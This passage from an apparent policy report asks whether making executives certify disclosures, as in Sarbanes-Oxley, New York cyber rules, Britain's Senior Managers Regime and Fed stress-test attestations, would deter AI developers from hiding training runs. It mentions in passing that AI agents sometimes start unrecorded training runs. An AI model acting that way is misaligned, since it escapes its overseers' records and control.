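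Certification cases are rare, but managers caught falsifying accounts have often lost their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, tracked all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department had identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them through explicit firing. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more or if the company was better governed.

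Many also lost money through SEC fines, losses on their shares and restrictions on their future employment. About 28%, or roughly 620 people, faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years. Most of the period was before Sarbanes-Oxley, so the threat of dismissal and prison did not depend on certification.

Bloomberg found that nearly half of the defendants convicted in corporate fraud cases over a five-year period served a year or less, according to ABA Journal's *Corp. Crime Crackdown*. More than a quarter served no time, and only 6% received ten years or more.

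The study by Karpoff and colleagues also covers only people whom the authorities had caught and named. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal's *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (2018) covers 2003 to 2015 and adds officers of companies that had faced investor lawsuits or made large accounting corrections, even where no regulator had acted. Only 39% of the officers lost their jobs when the misconduct came to light, and 25.9% ended up richer overall than if they had behaved honestly.

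The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one left out people in SEC cases who were also under criminal investigation, and some of its accounting corrections may have been honest mistakes. In the later study's sample, only 2.7% of the officers in SEC cases came out ahead, compared with 32.1% of those whose companies had only corrected their accounts. The discovery of false figures hurt officers much less than being pursued by name by a regulator.

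Certification may even protect some executives after an error comes out. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, in *Certification Effect of New Legislation*, propose that companies fully subject to Sarbanes-Oxley faced less pressure to punish their leaders after correcting their accounts, because complying with a strict law made the companies look well run. An AI developer's board could likewise keep an executive who signed a disclosure that omitted a training run, if the executive's paperwork had always been in order.

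## What happened when other financial regulators held named managers to account?

New York's financial regulator, its British counterpart and the US Federal Reserve all make named managers vouch for technical facts or answer for what their firms tell a regulator. These duties are closer to an attestation about training runs than Sarbanes-Oxley certifications are, because the signer often depends on specialists outside finance or on large technical datasets. In New York, companies have paid the penalties for false certifications. Britain banned a prominent banker from senior roles over a letter that other people had drafted. The Federal Reserve's form warns signers about criminal law, but prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over it.

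### New York's cybersecurity certification

Since 2018, the New York Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500. The regulation requires specific technical measures, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password.

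Under the original version, a firm could certify only if it met every requirement that applied to it, according to JD Supra. A firm with one known gap therefore had to either miss the filing deadline, which was itself a violation, or certify falsely. Firms also had to keep the supporting records for five years and show them to examiners on request.

The department began to act on bad certifications in 2021. That March, the lender Residential Mortgage Services agreed to pay $1.5 million. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the lender had certified its compliance while examiners were reviewing its records, and that the examiners found it had never fully investigated a break-in to an employee's email account. The chief information security officer made the certification, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021).

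A month later the brokerage National Securities agreed to pay $3 million. Alston & Bird called this the first announced order to fault a firm specifically for a false certification. Similar findings followed, including those covered in Orrick's *NYDFS, insurance company reach $1.8 million cyber breach settlement* (2021), the National Law Review and Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*.

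| Company | Penalty | Years falsely or improperly certified | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities (2021) | $3 million | 2018 | Incomplete multi-factor authentication; two incidents not reported to the department |
| First Unum and Paul Revere, insurers (2021) | $1.8 million | 2018 | No multi-factor authentication or equivalent |
| An insurance agency | $1.9 million | 2020 | Login controls and audit trails below the required standard; no certification at all for 2018 and 2019 |
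| Healthplex, an insurance agent (2025) | $2 million | 2018 to 2021 | No policy for deleting old emails; no multi-factor authentication for web access to email |

In 2022 the department collected larger sums from the cruise operator Carnival ($5 million) and the vision insurer EyeMed ($4.5 million) and faulted certifications in both cases.

The companies paid all these settlements, not the people who had signed. The department has sometimes tried to make the company bear the cost itself. It barred National Securities from using insurance to pay, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Two Settlements Show NYDFS' Hidden Power to Use Other States' Breach Laws*. Pillsbury describes a similar condition in the department's $2.25 million settlement with Delta Dental companies in April 2026. Even so, these amounts are small for large insurers. First Unum's parent company had revenue of about $12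 billion in 2021.

The First Unum case shows how a signer can wrongly certify compliance by trusting specialists. After a security incident, the company installed multi-factor authentication, but a configuration error let users skip the second check from more internet addresses than intended, and a second incident followed. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* notes that the company had again certified compliance. An officer who relied on the engineers' report that the system was in place would have had little chance of spotting the error.

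That officer would be in much the same position as the signer in Case C, who never heard about the contractor's fine-tune. Neither would have committed a crime under section 1001, but the company still paid a settlement that covered both incidents. The department treated certifications as false even though officers had certified compliance "to the best of" their knowledge on the original form. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the department was right.

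Most of these cases came to light through a data breach. An intruder eventually exploits a missing login control, and the investigation shows that the certification was wrong. An omitted training run may never cause an event that triggers an investigation. If the fine-tune in Case A restored the virology knowledge, the regulator might learn of it only after somebody had misused the model.

### Two signatures instead of one

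Before 2023, the board or a senior officer could sign the New York certification. Lewis Brisbois' *Cybersecurity* discussed whether the security chief counted as a senior officer. Amendments adopted in November 2023 settled this by requiring both the security chief and the firm's highest-ranking executive to sign, as Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) explains. The board must also understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though it may take advice.

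The amendments also changed what the two officers can sign. They may certify that the firm "materially" complied during the previous year or file a written acknowledgement that it did not. According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, the acknowledgement must identify every section the firm materially failed to meet and describe how far it fell short. It must also give a timetable for remediation or confirm that remediation is complete.

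A security chief understands the controls but may lack the money or authority to fix them, while a chief executive has both but may be unable to judge a technical report. When both must sign, the security chief can't leave the statement to a colleague who knows less, and the chief executive has a personal reason to ask questions. For removal documentation, the technical signer might be the head of the team that runs the training systems, who could check the filing against the run ledger. A second signature would be less useful in Case B, where the engineer and the signer both knew about the failed attempts and thought them unimportant.

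It is too early to tell from the settlements whether the new rule has made certifications more accurate, because those in the table all concern years before the change.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for failures because decisions had passed through so many committees. Banks must now record which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, approve people for these jobs and can fine or ban them.

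Under the regime's duty of responsibility, a regulator can punish a manager for something the firm did. It must prove that:

- the firm broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible for that area at the time; and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that idea before it took effect.

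This duty comes with the job and does not depend on a signature or on what the manager knew. Suppose a similar law covered AI developers and the company in the virology example broke it by filing an incomplete list. The manager responsible for the filing could be punished in Cases C and D, where there would be no offence under American criminal law. Not knowing about the runs would be no defence if a reasonable manager would have had someone compare the filing with the ledger.

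British regulators have sanctioned only a handful of senior bankers under the regime. The duty of responsibility does not appear to have led to a published penalty of its own by mid-2025. Regulators have instead relied on the regime's conduct rules, which among other things require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control the business they run.

One of those cases concerned reliance on specialists. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the sister company's written assurance that it was ready. He had not lied to anyone, but in 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check the basis for that assurance, including whether the sister company's subcontractors were ready. By the same standard, the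 signer of a removal filing could be at fault for accepting a clean sub-certification without asking how the subordinate had checked the list of runs.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators consulted on reforms intended to halve the regime's administrative burden. The proposals mainly concerned approvals and paperwork, such as how many jobs need a regulator's approval in advance, rather than the grounds for punishing a manager.

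### The Staley letter

Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015, is the best-known person punished under the regime. He had met the financier Jeffrey Epstein around 2000, when Staley ran JPMorgan's private bank and Epstein was a client. US authorities arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019. After press reports about their relationship, the FCA asked Barclays for written assurance that it was comfortable with any association between the two men.

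Barclays at first planned to send a letter from Staley himself. His personal lawyers advised a shorter one from the bank's chairman, Nigel Higgins. The bank's general counsel, Bob Hoyt, drafted it. An early version stated that Staley had met Epstein only occasionally since Epstein's release from prison. On 4 October, Higgins read a draft over the phone to Jonathan Davidson, a senior FCA official. The call lasted six minutes and neither man made a note. The Upper Tribunal concluded in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) that Davidson asked for the letter to state that Staley and Epstein were not close.

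Hoyt replaced the sentence about occasional meetings with one stating that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein. The new draft also put their last contact "well before" Staley joined Barclays. On 6 October Hoyt emailed the draft to Staley to check that he felt the language was "fair and accurate". They spoke for about five minutes the next day. The tribunal accepted Hoyt's account that Staley asked about the new wording, and that Hoyt replied that it seemed right given what Staley had told him, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley approved the letter, and Barclays sent it on 8 October. Davidson saw no need for further enquiries.

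The following month JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found documents about the relationship. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain more than 1,200 emails. In them, Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two men had spoken by phone in late October 2015, around when Barclays announced Staley's appointment. They also exchanged messages through Staley's daughter in 2016 and 2017.

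In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears appeals against regulators. The tribunal ruled against him unanimously in June 2025.

### Why the drafters did not protect him

The FCA accused Staley of recklessness, not dishonesty. A person is reckless in this sense if he takes a risk he is aware of when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about. The tribunal can infer that he was aware of the risk if it would have been obvious to a reasonable professional.

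Staley argued that he thought the FCA was asking only whether he had known of or taken part in Epstein's crimes, and that the letter answered that question accurately. He had not drafted the letter or chosen its words, and Hoyt had told him it would meet the FCA's needs. The tribunal said the letter would have been inaccurate even if the question had been that narrow. Hoyt and Higgins believed the wording because Staley had been playing down the friendship to Barclays since 2015, and he was the only person involved in preparing the letter who knew the facts firsthand.

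The tribunal found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and knew they might mislead the FCA. The case is therefore not a precedent for banning a busy executive who signs a technical document in good faith, as the word "reckless" might suggest. Staley most resembles the signer in Case A of the virology example, who knew about the hidden fine-tune while the staff compiling the filing relied on what they were told to include.

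A signer usually depends on specialists, but here the lawyers who wrote the letter depended on Staley to check it. They could advise him on what the FCA was asking, but not on whether he had been close to Epstein.

Davidson's request also gave the FCA a much plainer statement to test against the emails. The earlier phrase, "only occasional meetings", left some room for argument about how many meetings were occasional, but the letter then stated that there was no close relationship. A regulator would gain the same advantage by asking a developer to add "this list is complete".

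The British standard would still cover some signers whom American criminal law would not. An officer who knows that AI agents sometimes start unrecorded training runs, and signs without having anyone check the ledger, might not count as willfully blind in the United States. A British tribunal could find that officer reckless if the officer was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to ignore it.

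Senior managers must also disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to know, even if nobody asks. The tribunal judged Staley by this rule too, and said it could have found a breach even if he had acted with integrity. A duty this general would not support an American concealment conviction after *Safavian*. Britain can enforce it partly because the penalty is a fine or a ban rather than prison.

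The tribunal cut Staley's fine to £1,107,306.92 because Barclays had cancelled deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income. That figure included an extra 10% because the regulators had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) imposed the new fine and the ban on 23 July, almost six years after Barclays' letter to the FCA.

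Staley lost far more through his employer than through the fine. According to Barclays' *Findings of the Regulatory Decisions Committee* (2023), he forfeited or became ineligible for awards worth £17.8 million. An AI company could attach similar conditions to its executives' shares, although its board would have to be willing to enforce them.

The FCA might never have learned the truth if JPMorgan had not kept the emails. The tribunal found that when Staley described the relationship to Barclays, he had no reason to expect the emails to come out. A developer that trains models on its own computers may be the only organisation with a record of its training runs. If it rents computing power, the cloud provider's logs might show that a job ran, but not necessarily what it did.

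Two other British cases from the same summer also involved inaccurate information. The FCA fined Jean-Noel Alba £1,049,500 and banned him for giving it false and misleading information, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *New Notice in a Nutshell briefing* (2025). The Upper Tribunal's *Craig Francis Donaldson and David Thomas Arden v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) concerned two Metro Bank executives, after the bank told investors the wrong figure for its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The case was brought under stock-market rules that make executives liable if they were "knowingly concerned" in the company's breach. The tribunal reduced the penalties but did not cancel them.

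### Attesting to stress-test data

Each year the Federal Reserve tests whether large US banks could survive a severe recession. The banks supply the data in the FR Y-14 reports, some of which describe individual loans. No finance chief could check every entry personally, just as no AI executive could reconstruct every training run from memory.

Errors in this kind of data can change what a bank is allowed to do. In 2014 Bank of America discovered that it had overstated its regulatory capital, its cushion against losses, by about $4 billion. It had to suspend a planned dividend increase and share buyback and submit a new plan to the Federal Reserve.

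The Federal Reserve proposed an attestation for the FR Y-14 reports in 2012 and then abandoned it, according to The Clearing House's *TCH Comments on Contemplated FR Y-14 Attestation Requirement* (2015). It proposed one again in September 2015, this time only for the largest and most complex banks. The Federal Reserve (2015) said that banks generally followed its instructions but that it had still found material inaccuracies in their data. It hoped the attestation would make banks more accountable for the data and lead them to strengthen internal controls.

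The Clearing House, a trade group for large banks, objected in *TCH Submits FR Y-14 Comment Letter* (2015). It asked for qualifiers on the promise that reports followed the instructions. It also asked the Federal Reserve to wait until April 2018 before making American banks attest that their data was materially correct and their controls effective. Developers would probably ask for similar limits and delays, and those that had never kept a reliable run ledger would have some reason to.

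The requirement first applied to data for the end of 2016. The finance chief or an equivalent officer signs a cover page. According to the Federal Reserve, the page includes an acknowledgement that knowingly and willfully misrepresenting or omitting a material fact may lead to punishment under 18 U.S.C. 1001 and 1007. Section 1007 covers false statements meant to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and carries up to 30 years in prison. The acknowledgement creates no new crime, but an officer who has signed it would struggle to claim they didn't know the risk.

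The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14A/Q/M Annual Submission (data as of December 31) Attestation Cover Page* makes the board and senior management responsible for the controls over the data. A finance chief who relies on data specialists cannot check every figure, and therefore has to ask whether the system that produces the figures works. For training runs, the equivalent would be testing whether the scheduling software records every job and whether the filing matches those records.

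Banks must also report material errors and material weaknesses in their controls as they find them. If the project manager in Case C mentioned the contractor's fine-tune a month after the filing, a rule like the Federal Reserve's would require the company to correct the filing, provided the omission was material. Keeping quiet would then break a specific duty to disclose, and prosecutors need such a duty for a concealment charge under section 1001.

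Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the attestation improved the data, because banks' individual submissions are confidential and the errors before and after 2016 cannot be counted. In 2020 the Federal Reserve ordered Citigroup, one of the large banks subject to the requirement, to fix weaknesses that included how it managed data quality. In 2024 it fined the bank $60.6 million for making too little progress. These actions suggest that a finance chief's signature was not enough to get a large organisation's records in order, although they concerned the bank's data in general and don't prove that its stress-test attestations were false.

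## Did certification make company reports more honest?

Company accounts became more cautious after executives began certifying them in 2002, at least for a few years, but too much else changed at the same time for anyone to say how much certification contributed. Experiments on honesty oaths isolate the effect of a promise much better, but participants could gain only pennies by lying.

### The sworn statements of August 2002

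The cleanest test of certification comes from a one-off order the SEC issued in June 2002, before the permanent rules took effect. The *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. It required each company's chief executive and finance chief to swear to a standard text or explain, also under oath, what would make it incorrect. They also had to say whether they had reviewed their statement with the board's audit committee. The SEC expected a response to take about 25 hours, five times its later estimate for a section 302 certification.

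The officers were vouching for finished work, as the signer of removal documentation would be. According to the SEC, their statements covered the company's latest annual report and everything important it had filed since. CU Times' *SEC publishes list of companies ordered to certify accuracy and completeness* (2002) quoted the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, as saying officers would have to swear that "they've left nothing important out". Officers swore to less than this in the standard text, which covered only material facts and only to the best of their knowledge.

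About 690 of the companies had to file by 14 August. The SEC found fault with 16 of them, according to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002), and many of those, including Enron and WorldCom, already had notorious accounting problems. *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) examined statements from 833 companies on the SEC's list. Of these, 816 followed the required wording exactly, 12 were in the wrong format, and only five explained why officers could not swear to that wording.

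HealthSouth's leaders swore to its false accounts too.

### How investors reacted

If investors thought the oaths meant something, share prices should have risen when a company's officers swore. Economists looked for this with event studies. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then compare the actual return on the day of interest with the return that this pattern predicts:

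abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average return when the market is flat.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no abnormal returns when companies certified, and none around 15 August for those that had failed to certify. Trading volume and the size of price swings did not change significantly either. Haslem's explanation, quoted by Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

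Two other studies did find a reaction. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, reported positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies that certified by 14 August. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares also narrowed, which usually means that traders are less worried about dealing with someone better informed. The gains were larger for companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively or had used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

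*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) examined 40 parent companies of banks, all of which certified. On the day they certified, their shares beat expectations by an average of only 0.2% to 0.3%, which could easily have been chance. But when the first two banks certified on 31 July, their shares rose by more than 2% relative to expectations. Shares in banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, by 0.45% to 0.75%, perhaps because investors now expected those banks to follow. A bank's gains on 31 July and on its own certification day together came to 0.85% to 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

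Adding a second day gives an effect more chances to appear, and 31 July was also the day after President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But Hirtle found no abnormal gain on the same days in the shares of the 25 next-largest banks, which the Act covered and the SEC's order did not.

### Why the studies disagree

The companies in the samples differed. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, and Hirtle found larger gains at banks that were especially hard to assess, such as those whose debt the rating agencies disagreed about. Chang and colleagues also found larger gains at companies that investors had particular reason to doubt. In a sample of nearly 700 companies, most of them under no suspicion, a real effect on a minority could fail to show up in the average.

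Another likely cause is that investors had already guessed the news by the time each bank certified. If Hirtle had looked only at each bank's own certification day, she too would have reported no significant reaction.

Griffin (2003), working with David Lont, criticised Bhattacharya's team on more technical grounds. To judge whether price swings were unusually large, the team had compared them with an average that included the certification days, which makes a jump harder to see. The team had also not allowed for earnings announcements on some of the same dates. Griffin and Lont measured how far shares moved in either direction and found larger movements when the order took effect, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first certified.

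Larger swings are not a sign of greater trust, however. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. Bai and colleagues' study reports gains for companies that followed the wording exactly, but it does not settle the disagreement because its average standardised gain, about 127, looks like a calculation error. On that scale, chance alone would nearly always give a company a score between −3 and 3.

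The most plausible reading is that the oaths somewhat reassured investors about companies they already doubted but gave them little information about the others. This suggests that the most informative removal documentation would include an officer's sworn explanation of why the list might be incomplete.

None of these studies measured honesty. Share prices reflect what investors believe, which may be false. If HealthSouth's shares had risen after its leaders swore to false accounts, an event study would have counted the gain as evidence that certification worked. An event study could also miss a real improvement in accuracy from certification, because prices might not move if investors had expected it.

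Corrections to past accounts would be more direct evidence. Officers who reviewed their reports before swearing to them might have found errors, but Griffin and Lont noted that the first certifications did not lead to a large number of corrected earnings. Either most of the accounts were sound, or officers swore to errors they had missed or chosen not to correct.

### What changed in the accounts

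Other researchers examined companies' accounts for signs of manipulation. Profit differs from cash received because accountants make adjustments based on estimates, such as how much of the money owed by customers will never arrive. These adjustments, called accruals, are an easy way to inflate profit, and HealthSouth used one of them. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, and treat any difference between the actual and predicted accruals as possible manipulation. The method is crude because an honest company can also show a difference in an unusual year.

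Managers can also raise reported profit by changing what the company does. They might cut research spending, or offer discounts in December to bring forward sales that would have happened in January. Researchers call this real earnings management. It can harm the business, but the accounts may still be accurate.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) is the best-known comparison of the two methods. Cohen and colleagues found that manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased afterwards. They concluded that companies had switched from accruals to real earnings management.

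On this evidence, reports became more honest in a narrow sense, but some managers found another way to reach the same profit target. AI developers might adapt similarly if officers had to vouch for a list of training runs. A product team could connect the model to a searchable library of virology papers instead of fine-tuning it to restore its virology knowledge. This wouldn't change the model's weights, so the list of runs would be complete even though the model could still answer the dangerous questions.

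*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) also found lower unexplained accruals after the Act. Companies had become more conservative, meaning readier to report bad news than good. Greater caution does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, because an officer afraid of prison might prefer figures that are too low. Similarly, someone signing an AI training disclosure might list every trivial test job to be safe. A regulator would probably prefer that to an omission, although a long list can make the important runs harder to spot.

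*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, a later study, challenges both the switch and the lasting improvement. It found that accrual and real earnings management both fell soon after the reforms. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accrual manipulation eventually returned to its old level. If that is right, the improvement in the accounts wore off even though executives were still signing the same certifications.

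### Why the signature is hard to isolate

Before-and-after studies need something to compare with, and from the end of August 2002 every company that filed periodic reports with the SEC had to certify them. Several other changes arrived at about the same time:

- Arthur Andersen collapsed after a conviction, later overturned, for obstructing the Enron investigation. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to distrust the old accounts.
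- The Act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which began inspecting the largest audit firms in 2003.
- Larger companies had to have outside auditors examine their internal controls from late 2004, and many began preparing well before that.
- The stock-market boom had ended. Cohen and colleagues found that the growth in accrual manipulation before 2002 had coincided with growth in pay linked to the share price, so weaker temptation could explain part of the fall.

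An improvement in 2003 cannot have come from control audits, which had not yet happened, though it could have come from preparations for them. The other three causes also remain possible.

More recent research has isolated the effect of the internal-control rules better than the effect of the signature. In 2010 Peter Iliev compared small companies just above and below a size threshold. Those above it had to assess and audit their controls in 2004, while those below it were given more time. Both groups already had to certify their reports. Iliev found that the companies subject to the control rules reported more conservative earnings. The control rules, rather than certification, could therefore have produced some of the caution that the before-and-after studies found.

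*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified their annual reports before the law required it were less likely to inflate their earnings. But executives with clean accounts have less to fear from signing, so the voluntary signatures may have revealed which companies were already honest without making any of them more honest. A regulator could use this signal by inviting AI developers to attest voluntarily and looking harder at those that declined, but it would lose the signal once signing became compulsory.

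### The retracted study on where to sign

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers can randomly choose who makes a promise. The most famous result turned out to be false. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top rather than the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment with a car insurer, in which customers who signed at the top supposedly reported driving about 10% more miles.

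In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments that found no such benefit. The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, a pattern real drivers would never produce. The journal retracted the original paper that September.

Even if the result had been sound, it would have shown little about whether signing makes people more honest, because everyone in the insurance experiment signed and only the position of the signature varied.

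### An experiment with 21 oaths

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that did include people who made no promise (*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, 2024). Mazar and Dan Ariely, who both co-wrote the retracted paper, were among the many collaborators. Zickfeld alone managed and analysed the data, which are public, and the team registered its plans in advance.

In the experiment, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a tax game online. Each player sorted numbers into odd and even in four timed rounds and earned a penny for every second left on the clock. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Players faced no penalty for underreporting. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of 21 oaths or none, and measured tax compliance, the share of true income that a player reported.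 The table shows some of the results.

| Promise | Average tax compliance | Players who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To provide honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To provide honest information when reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The general promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The general promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
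| The general promise, made to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

On average, an oath raised compliance by 3.9 percentage points. This effect was 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the size that researchers usually call small (0.2). Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement. The most effective oath named the exact thing that players might lie about and cut the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated its benefit at 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after adjusting for the luck that usually inflates the best result when many are compared.

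The four oaths with no convincing effect included solemn appeals to honour and trust, while the more successful oaths tended to make the rules clearer. The researchers suggest that people cheat more readily when a situation is ambiguous enough for them to keep thinking of themselves as honest. The ranking is only suggestive, because after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers could not show that any of the more elaborate oaths worked better than the general promise.

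The content of the oath mattered more than how people took it. For most wordings, typing out the oath worked about as well as ticking a box, but with the most effective wording, average compliance was 92.4% among people who typed it and 86.9% among those who ticked a box. Taking the oath just before reporting worked slightly better than taking it before the game.

The team asked several groups, including behavioural scientists and people working in finance, to forecast the results, and no group picked the best oath. A regulator should therefore not rely on instinct to judge which attestation will make signers most honest.

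### From pennies to executives

An average player earned 49 pence and could gain about 17 pence by reporting nothing, whereas an executive who hides a training run may be protecting a product launch or a career. Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* quotes Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, as saying that it is difficult to generalise from the game even to real tax evasion. Another researcher, Sebastian Hafenbrädl, is more hopeful about the workplace. In IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), he suggests using specific oaths where employees report information that is hard to verify, as a list of training runs would be.

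Other experiments give mixed support. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, researchers offered future managers the chance to sign an oath to tell the truth before a game in which they could mislead another player. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The oath worked much better against selfish lies than against lies that benefited both players. Attestation might therefore be less effective with an officer who conceals a training run, because the officer may feel that the lie helps colleagues and harms nobody in particular.

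*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports experiments in several countries in which oaths slightly reduced dishonesty overall but increased it in one experiment. It also reports that earlier studies, especially those outside the laboratory, had often found no effect.

The finding about clear wording probably applies best to AI training disclosures, because it concerns the excuses people make to themselves, and executives make them too. In Case B of the virology example, a promise that the filing is "accurate" would let the signer keep treating the failed attempts as too unimportant to list. If the signer had to state that the list included failed and discarded runs, it would be harder to leave them out and still feel honest.

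Certification is less likely to help in Case A, because the signer hid the fine-tune deliberately. Even with the most effective oath, nearly one in five players cheated for very small sums, and HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, signed despite his alarm at the new certification.

The experiments don't apply to Cases C and D, because every player knew exactly how much they had earned, while the signers in those cases had never heard of the missing runs. Certification could help in such cases only by making the company search its records, which a one-person game cannot test.

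Players also made their promise once, while executives certify every quarter and may stop noticing the words. On the other hand, the experiment left out punishment, the main thing that a law could add. Zickfeld's collaborators considered variations that included a punishment, among others, but voted to leave them out. The results therefore show what a promise can do when there is no penalty for breaking it, whereas an officer who lied in an attestation would risk prison.

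## Would the threat outweigh the gain from hiding a run?

The threat of prison gives an officer a reason not to lie, but a weak one if nobody is likely to find the undisclosed run. Under a simple economic model that weighs such a threat against the gain from an offence, a better chance of discovery would usually deter hidden training runs more than a longer sentence would. It is also harder to achieve. Most corporate frauds seem to go undetected even though banks, customers and auditors keep their own records, and a short fine-tune may leave no record outside the company.

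### A model of the signer's choice

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, he assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He writes the value that an offender expects from the offence as:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

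Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment in money terms. U converts money into satisfaction. Becker calculates the cost of prison as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom. A year in prison therefore usually costs a highly paid executive more than it costs someone on a low income.

The model needs two changes for the signer of removal documentation. An officer can lose a job without a conviction, so career damage needs its own term. Prosecutors must also prove that the signer knew about the run, which may be impossible even after someone has found it. If the signer cares only about the average outcome, and not about risk as such, the signer hides a run when:

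G > d × (J + k × c × S)

- G is the signer's personal gain from hiding the run instead of disclosing it.
- d is the chance that the regulator learns of the omission.
- J is the career damage that follows discovery, such as lost pay, shares and reputation, whether or not prosecutors act.
- k is the chance, after discovery, that prosecutors can prove the signer knew about the run.
- c is the chance that, with such proof, they bring charges and win a conviction.
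- S is the criminal penalty in money, meaning the amount the signer would pay to avoid the likely sentence.

### Case A with invented numbers

In Case A, the signer hid a fine-tune that had restored the virology knowledge in a released model. Suppose releasing the model on time is worth $2 million to the signer in bonus and shares. Discovery would do $5 million of damage to the signer's career, and the signer would pay $10 million to avoid the likely sentence. The chance of discovery is 20%. Prosecutors have a 40% chance of proving what the signer knew and, if they can, a 50% chance of a conviction. These figures are invented to show how the formula works.

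If the run is discovered, the expected criminal penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $2 million. Career damage brings the total to $7 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1.4 million. That is less than the gain, so the signer hides the run. The table shows how the result changes.

| Situation | Loss after discovery | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Signer's choice (gain: $2 million) |
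|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criminal penalty | $5 million | 20% | $1.0 million | Hide |
| Starting numbers | $7 million | 20% | $1.4 million | Hide |
| Maximum sentence doubles, and S with it | $9 million | 20% | $1.8 million | Hide |
| Chance of discovery doubles | $7 million | 40% | $2.8 million | Disclose |

Doubling the chance of discovery has more effect than doubling the sentence because it doubles the expected career damage as well as the expected criminal penalty. Under the starting numbers, the signer has only a 4% chance of suffering the criminal penalty. The table also overstates the effect of a longer sentence, since judges rarely impose the maximum. Eghbal Saffarinia, the housing official who left loans off his disclosure forms, faced up to 20 years on some counts and received a year and a day.

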